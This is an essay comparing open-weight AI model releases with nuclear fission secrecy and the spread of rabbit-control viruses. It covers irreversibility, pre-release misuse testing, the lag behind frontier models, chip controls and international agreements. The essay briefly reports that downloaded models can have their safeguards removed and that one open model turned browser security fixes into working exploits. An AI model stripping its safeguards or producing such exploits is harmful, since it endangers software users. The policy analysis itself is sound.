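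The Court's decision will affect who can legally publish such files, but it won't remove existing copies. Other designers have also produced much more advanced guns than the Liberator. In 2020 one group released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without regulated gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since used it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

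An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on computers the developer controls and users send requests to those computers. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department told it that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

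A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests such models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the developer's options as "lost permanently" on release. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the people who most want the unsafe one have no reason to switch.

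Many customers see this permanence as an advantage. A company that builds its business on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model, raise the price or obey an order to shut it down. The June withdrawal showed that hosted models can be recalled, and it gave every business that relied on them a reason to look for an alternative.

In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the files publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leaked files still work, but they matter little now because free models that run on a phone perform better.

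### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, after holding them back for nine months over fears of misuse. It then published no language model's weights for more than five years. Pressure to publish again grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote soon afterward that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. OpenAI planned a release for that July, but Altman postponed it for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

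The tests were meant to show the worst a skilled and well-funded misuser could do. OpenAI's researchers adapted the larger model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, one of the company's hosted models, and with other developers' open-weight models. The adapted model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. Compared with the other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

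On one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the closed model, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

So the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 was safe enough. There wasn't much room for error, since in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT agent, as High risk in biology. If that judgment had proved too cautious or too lax, OpenAI could have changed the agent's safeguards the same day, but it could not do this for gpt-oss after releasing its weights.

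The comparison with other open models is stronger evidence for the release. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, and a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores about 146, although the margins of error overlap. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had reached about 152. If OpenAI had held gpt-oss back, someone planning to misuse it could have downloaded a roughly equivalent model instead.

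But a capability score doesn't measure how easily people can run a model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one fits on a good laptop. People who could not have run larger competing models may therefore have gained access to a capable one.

### How far behind open models are

According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earliest closed model that performed as well.

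Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch AI's own estimates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined GLM-5.2, a June 2026 release it considered probably the most capable open model at the time. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

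| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
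| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that public tests make open models look more capable than they are, perhaps because developers have trained on similar material. The lag could also grow. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

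AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities without the safeguards. Some of those abilities are already publicly available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

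### Reasons to wait and reasons to publish

Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, its developer has to find any dangerous abilities before publishing it. Tests are not very good at ruling them out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools, so a test on release day may miss some of what it can later do. A developer therefore needs a wider margin of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

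*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open their models in stages, publishing the weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. A developer could first host a model for several months and see how people misuse it. The delay would have option value because the developer would learn things that laboratory tests can't reveal.

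People who favor openness reply that only marginal risk should count, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. By that standard, releasing gpt-oss was an easy decision. But the standard is hard to apply because experts disagree about what people can already do. It also allows risks to build up. If each new open model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every release looks minor, yet after 20 releases the risk is more than two and a half times what it was.

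The marginal argument also applies to the benefits. Suppose the effects of the earlier release with an expected value of 4 would build up evenly over five years, but a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months anyway. The release then changes only 4 of the 60 months, and its expected value falls to about 0.27. An expected value of −4 would likewise become about −0.27, so the rival's plans make the decision less important but don't turn a bad release into a good one. The developer's private gain from being first does not shrink in the same way, so competition can lead it to publish a model it would otherwise have held back.

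Releasing weights has benefits that a hosted model can't fully provide. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, accepts that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. But it argues that open models increase competition, let customers keep their data private and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Outside researchers can also examine the weights directly, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this.

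There is some evidence that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks the defensive case is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

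Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access always favors defenders, since a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open ones.

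Amodei's example also limits the more hopeful argument that old models lose their advantage. In computer security, an old model often becomes less dangerous without being recalled, because defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, much as most computers became immune to the Conficker worm. But human immune systems can't be updated like software, so a model that can help somebody make a dangerous virus may remain just as useful for that, however outdated it is in other respects, until governments have better vaccines, filters and monitoring in place.

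### Chips as a chokepoint

Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $36 an hour if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Most hobbyists could not afford this hardware, but a company, a university or a criminal gang easily could. An early brain emulation might need 20,000 such chips.

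Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less, so even hobbyists don't have to wait long. Running a model on someone else's hardware can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Chip controls therefore can't prevent small-scale misuse of published weights. They could still limit anyone who wants to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, because that would take a large data center.

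Chips are a better chokepoint for making new models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, the training would take 2,000 chips twelve weeks and cost about $8 million in chip rental. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost. Many companies could afford the chips but lack the expertise, so the number of possible publishers depends on both.

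Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to act against smuggling, mainly to keep authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage. Amodei adds that this would also slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Developers can get around chip limits through distillation, which means training a model partly on the answers of a better one. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. If so, a company that keeps its weights secret may still help someone else publish a similar model.

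### What companies and governments have agreed

Most of the restraint so far comes from companies' own policies. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published rules for what they would do if a model crossed a danger threshold, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 other large developers promised to do the same. A developer might, for example, limit access to approved users. Under its policy, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. But Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would follow these policies under pressure, and each policy binds only the company that wrote it. Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own policy, according to Özcan and colleagues.

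Commercial interests can also lead companies to keep weights private. Meta did much to popularize open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's servers. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others closed.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act excuses the makers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the required paperwork, unless a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, though larger open models may exceed it. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold if it thinks they are dangerous enough.

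The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This would work for a hosted model, but for an open one it could stop further downloads from the developer without affecting copies that people already had. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

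In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed AI models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. If so, the review leaves out American models that developers couldn't fix after release.

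Some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that open models should meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. Amodei similarly wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model. He points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since most of the people likely to cause harm don't work for those businesses.

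A licensing system might also face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. If the Supreme Court takes the Liberator case, its ruling could help settle the question, because weights, like gun files, are data that people mainly use to make a machine do something.

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more openness and open-source development, and also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mostly deal with matters such as content and user rights. The researchers found no international consensus on open weights as of July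 2025, and governments don't appear to have reached one since.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another company considers too dangerous to publish. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably wouldn't slow China and would push users toward Chinese models.

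One developer's restraint delays the release of a dangerous model less when more developers are close behind. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance per month of publishing a model with some dangerous ability. On average, the first such model appears after about 2.4 months. If one developer drops out, the average rises to 2.9 months, a delay of about two weeks. With only two developers to begin with, one dropping out would raise the average from 5.3 months to 10.

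Competition among the Chinese developers looks more like the case with five. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a model of similar size, three days later. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the world would probably have gained very little time. A developer well ahead of everyone else can gain more time by withholding a model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, no open model could match it, so defenders had months to prepare.

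Publishing a model's weights gives rivals a starting point for their own models and makes them look secretive if they don't publish too. DeepSeek's R1 seems to have put pressure on OpenAI in this way. Withholding weights can also ease the pressure on other developers to publish, though it is difficult to say by how much.

An agreement on open weights would have one advantage over the Montreal Protocol, because nobody could gain much by breaking it secretly. Developers publish weights so that people will use them, so everyone would know about a violation within hours. Illegal production of CFC-11 took years to notice and locate, but countries could then stop it. With weights, the other parties would know who was responsible almost at once but could do nothing about the copies. They could still punish the developer, which would matter to a company that planned to publish again. This is an important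 difference from the earlier game theory, which considered a single release and so had no repeat to deter.

An agreement would also involve fairly few parties for now. Four Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so a deal between China and the United States could cover nearly everything close to the frontier. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing for biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. But an agreement would have to set its limits before an open model crossed them, and open models are only about half a year behind the frontier in hacking.

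## Nuclear weapons: knowledge that spread and materials that could be guarded

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade every laboratory that could publish a dangerous result to withhold it, much as an agreement on AI model weights would require developers to withhold them. They failed, and the basic principles of the atomic bomb have been public since 1945. But a bomb also needs a kind of uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, and governments have mostly been able to control those materials.

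### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hitting an atom could release two more, each of those could do the same, and the reaction would grow explosively. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share such results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, his British colleagues thought that the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

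In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Whether this could lead to a bomb depended on how many new neutrons each split released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

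On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. The letter was easy to ignore, because he said its only purpose was to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of keeping results secret. In March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

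The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold them. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication.

On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that journals delay printing physicists' papers. Physicists would still submit them, so that they kept the credit for their discoveries, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the plan would work.

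The surviving letters and cables between Joliot and Szilard show how the plan failed. Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers already had news of the Washington laboratory's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a much rarer and harmless effect. Joliot cabled back that he had considered the question and favored publishing. He later explained that he supported the idea in principle, but any agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the problem.

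The French also refused partly because they believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted, too, that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Yet Weart found that when the French first detected the neutrons, only the Columbia group was running a similar experiment. Joliot's group turned down an agreement partly because it overestimated how many competitors it had.

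In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about uranium. American physicists kept publishing for about another year, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and self-censorship soon became fairly complete.

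By the spring of 1940, anyone could read that a chain reaction might be possible, but three important discoveries made that spring stayed secret. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work in a reactor, Louis Turner realized that reactors could make plutonium for bombs, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. Keeping the carbon result secret may have mattered most, because German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and built their project around heavy water, which they struggled to obtain.

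In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that this probably meant a bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that the bomb would have taken only a year or two longer without them.

### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

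The US government published Smyth's account within a week of bombing Hiroshima. It explained in general terms how a bomb works and described several ways to produce the material for one. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb later argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

The US government tried to keep the workings of the hydrogen bomb secret. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist, worked out its basic principle from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print his article. Morland thought secrecy protected the people who ran the weapons program from public debate. The Department of Energy persuaded a judge to block publication, but dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The article appeared in November.

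The lawsuit made things worse for the government. MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that it drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. It also turned hydrogen bomb secrets into a free-speech cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

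This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, but no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and an atomic bomb needs fissile material, which a country cannot get from an article.

### Why bombs did not spread as fast as knowledge

The expensive part of a nuclear weapon is the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. By contrast, Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity.

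Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, but weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The two main forms of uranium are chemically almost identical, so factories have to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Making enough for one bomb in a year takes roughly 5,000 centrifuges of an early design. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The workforce that built the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000.

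Plants like these are hard to hide. They need specialized equipment that exporting countries can refuse to sell, and they leave traces that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

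Governments can even recall the material. From 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. At times this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

The control weakens once a country has enriched a lot of uranium, because most of the work goes into the early stages. Enriching uranium to 60% takes well over 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm afterward where the uranium was, and a stockpile that small is much easier to hide than the plant that enriched it.

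### What governments have achieved

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they have about 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of around 70,000 in 1986. The United States and Russia own nearly 90% of them.

More countries have given up trying to build nuclear weapons than have succeeded. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya explored or pursued them and stopped. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996.

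South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. As the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, the government saw less need for the weapons, and it also wanted to end the country's isolation. It took its six bombs apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the program in 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the country's remaining uranium against its production records. Officials had destroyed many of the design documents, but South Africa still had the uranium and the people who had worked on the program, so it could have reversed the recall.

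The agreements behind this record are in mixed condition in late 2026. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Members can withdraw with three months' notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no country except North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

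Chokepoints therefore gave governments time to make agreements and repair them. Another nuclear-armed country is dangerous, but it can't give everyone else the bomb by posting a file online, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several failures.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. People learn it from each other and through practice. If everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skills could die out, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore partly disagree with the common view that nuclear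 weapons can't be uninvented.

Some of the evidence comes from the original bomb project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, arguing that designing a bomb would be easy once the material was available. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would run the laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were working on practical problems the physicists had not expected.

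MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, without discussing anything classified. The designers had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25% of a test's actual yield. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up.

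A third kind of evidence is how long other countries took. The table uses MacKenzie's dates for the first six countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

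Every later program took longer than the first, even though a spy had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master part of it. An American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq spent about fifteen years and bought a lot of modern equipment, but had not built a bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

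MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these comparisons are not conclusive. Most countries had to make their own fissile material, so the dates don't show how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the people they interviewed opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress experience and testing. Most had also worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones.

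The best evidence against this view is a secret American experiment in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public information. After about three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lies in making the parts.

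MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons for caution. Unlike the first builders, anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible. They could learn related skills in the nuclear power industry or from work on conventional explosives. And a group content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the difficulty. Ted Taylor, the bomb designer, thought that a small group with stolen material could build a bomb, while Teller dismissed the garage bomb as a myth.

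Later experience supports the claim that skills fade. When the United States refurbished some of its warheads in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Engineers worked out how to make Fogbank again, but this took years and cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned.

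Faded skills would help a disarmament agreement mainly by giving other countries time to react. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of noticing a secret program. A country that can rebuild its weapons in one year has a 70% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that needs five years has about a 17% chance.

Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament would mean unmaking the whole system around the weapons, including the institutions that run it and the meaning people attach to having a bomb. That takes many years of continued agreement. This approach would also do nothing about a technology that needs no special skill.

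### If bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom imagines such a technology in a story called "easy nukes". Suppose physics were different, and Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Before long, a clever student could work it out alone.

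Suppose he convinced the US government anyway, and it banned nuclear physics. It would have to close university departments without explaining why, and thousands of unemployed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would succeed and tell their friends. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

The government could try to control the ingredients instead. Society could not do without metal, but after a few cities had been destroyed, the government might ban glass and confiscate batteries. People would hide some, so police would have to search homes, pay informants and punish possession very harshly. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can make a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people rebuild.

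Bostrom uses this story to argue that most remedies would not be enough. Nobody can stop all invention, and changing people's motives would not help much. If one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the punishment, the world has about 8,000 such people. Halving that number would help only if 8,000 were enough to devastate civilization but 4,000 were not. Since the number needed to do this with a new weapon might be anywhere from one to thousands, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%.

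That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop nearly everyone who tries. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if somebody seems to be building a weapon. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income.

Policing within countries would not be enough if one country refused to take part, because anyone who wanted to build a weapon could go there. The world would therefore need an authority that could make every country comply. Since a surveillance system takes years to build, while a discovery might spread in days, governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it. They could keep it mostly switched off until then, but Bostrom admits that a future tyrant would have it ready to use.

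Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for governments to do all this, to be weighed against other reasons that he mostly leaves aside. He does not conclude that they should do it. He also allows for milder cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, and ordinary policing might be enough.

### Critics of the remedies

Some critics think universal surveillance would be more dangerous than the technologies it is meant to stop. Governments often fail to do what is good for the world even when they can. Economists have criticized farm subsidies for centuries, for example, but most countries still pay them because a small, well-organized group benefits. A government that could watch everyone might use that power mainly to stay in office, and even create threats to justify itself.

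Mistakes would also be common. If the system wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people worldwide, or about 100 for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Bostrom thinks the public would accept imprisoning that many people after several cities had been destroyed, but it almost certainly would not accept this before any attack.

The same critics would rather speed up protective inventions, such as vaccines against engineered viruses, and leave most choices about technology to individuals, whose mistakes are smaller than a world government's. But vaccines can take years to develop and distribute, and nothing comparable protects people from a nuclear explosion. Others reply that surveillance could be limited to a few dangerous activities and end when the danger passed, although governments have often kept emergency powers longer than they promised.

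Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. One reason for doubt is that if ruin were easy, it would probably have happened by now. Nielsen answers that chance produces only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while scientists search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which puts out ordinary fires, and magnesium sands, which can burn in carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never see a fire until they had learned enough chemistry to start one that burned everything.

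Because of the danger, Nielsen doubts that scientists should pursue open research forever, but he wants a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of a free society. He suggests making safety profitable, for example by taxing companies for the risks their technologies impose on others. This could change what companies choose to invent, but it would not stop someone who already had the glass, the metal and the battery.

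## Gene drives and other organisms released to spread by themselves

An animal released into the wild feeds itself and breeds, so governments can't stop its spread by guarding a material it needs, as they can guard the uranium for a bomb. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, released about two dozen wild rabbits from England to hunt. Within a decade there were millions, according to *Rooting Out Invasive Species*, partly because the mild winters let them breed all year.

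Nobody tried to stop Austin, and there was little reason to. Settlers had kept domestic rabbits since 1788, and *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* notes that these spread only locally. Austin's neighbors therefore had seventy years of evidence that rabbits were harmless, though only from tame breeds.

Australians have been trying to get rid of the rabbits ever since. Western Australia built more than 3,000 kilometers of fences, but the rabbits got past them. In the 1930s scientists tested the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, but it hardly spread because they had released it in dry country without the mosquitoes that carry it. They tried again in wetter places in 1950, and the virus spread across the southeast within one summer. It cut rabbit numbers by over 90%. Two years later the virus was becoming milder and the rabbits more resistant, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis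 in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Rabbits still cost Australian farming more than A$200 million a year and affect 322 threatened species, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

### A virus the government had refused

In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a second virus, which causes rabbit hemorrhagic disease, in pens on an island off South Australia. It escaped to the mainland, probably carried by insects, and killed millions of rabbits within months. A group of New Zealand farmers and regional councils applied to import the virus to control rabbits. The agriculture ministry turned them down on 2 July 1997, partly because too little was known about how the disease would behave in New Zealand.

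About eight weeks later, officials confirmed the virus in dead rabbits near Cromwell, a farming district in the South Island. Someone, presumably a farmer, had smuggled it in. The ministry restricted the movement of rabbits and tried to contain the outbreak, but farmers were already spreading the virus by mixing the organs of infected rabbits into bait. Within weeks it had turned up across much of the South Island. In September the government gave up and made it legal to spread the virus. No court ever convicted anyone of bringing it in.

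New Zealand is an island country with some of the world's strictest border controls on living things, yet its ban on the virus lasted less than two months. The smugglers may have meant well, like the actors in the unilateralist's curse, but they also stood to gain, since rabbits were eating their pasture. Once the virus was loose, the government had little reason to keep forbidding its use, so the people who had broken the ban got the virus they had asked for.

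The virus doesn't infect people, and many farmers were pleased with it at first. But the homemade bait probably made it less effective, because weak doses left some rabbits alive and immune. In 2018 the government approved a newer strain through the normal process. The smugglers may therefore have brought rabbit control forward by a few years but reduced its benefit.

### How a gene drive spreads

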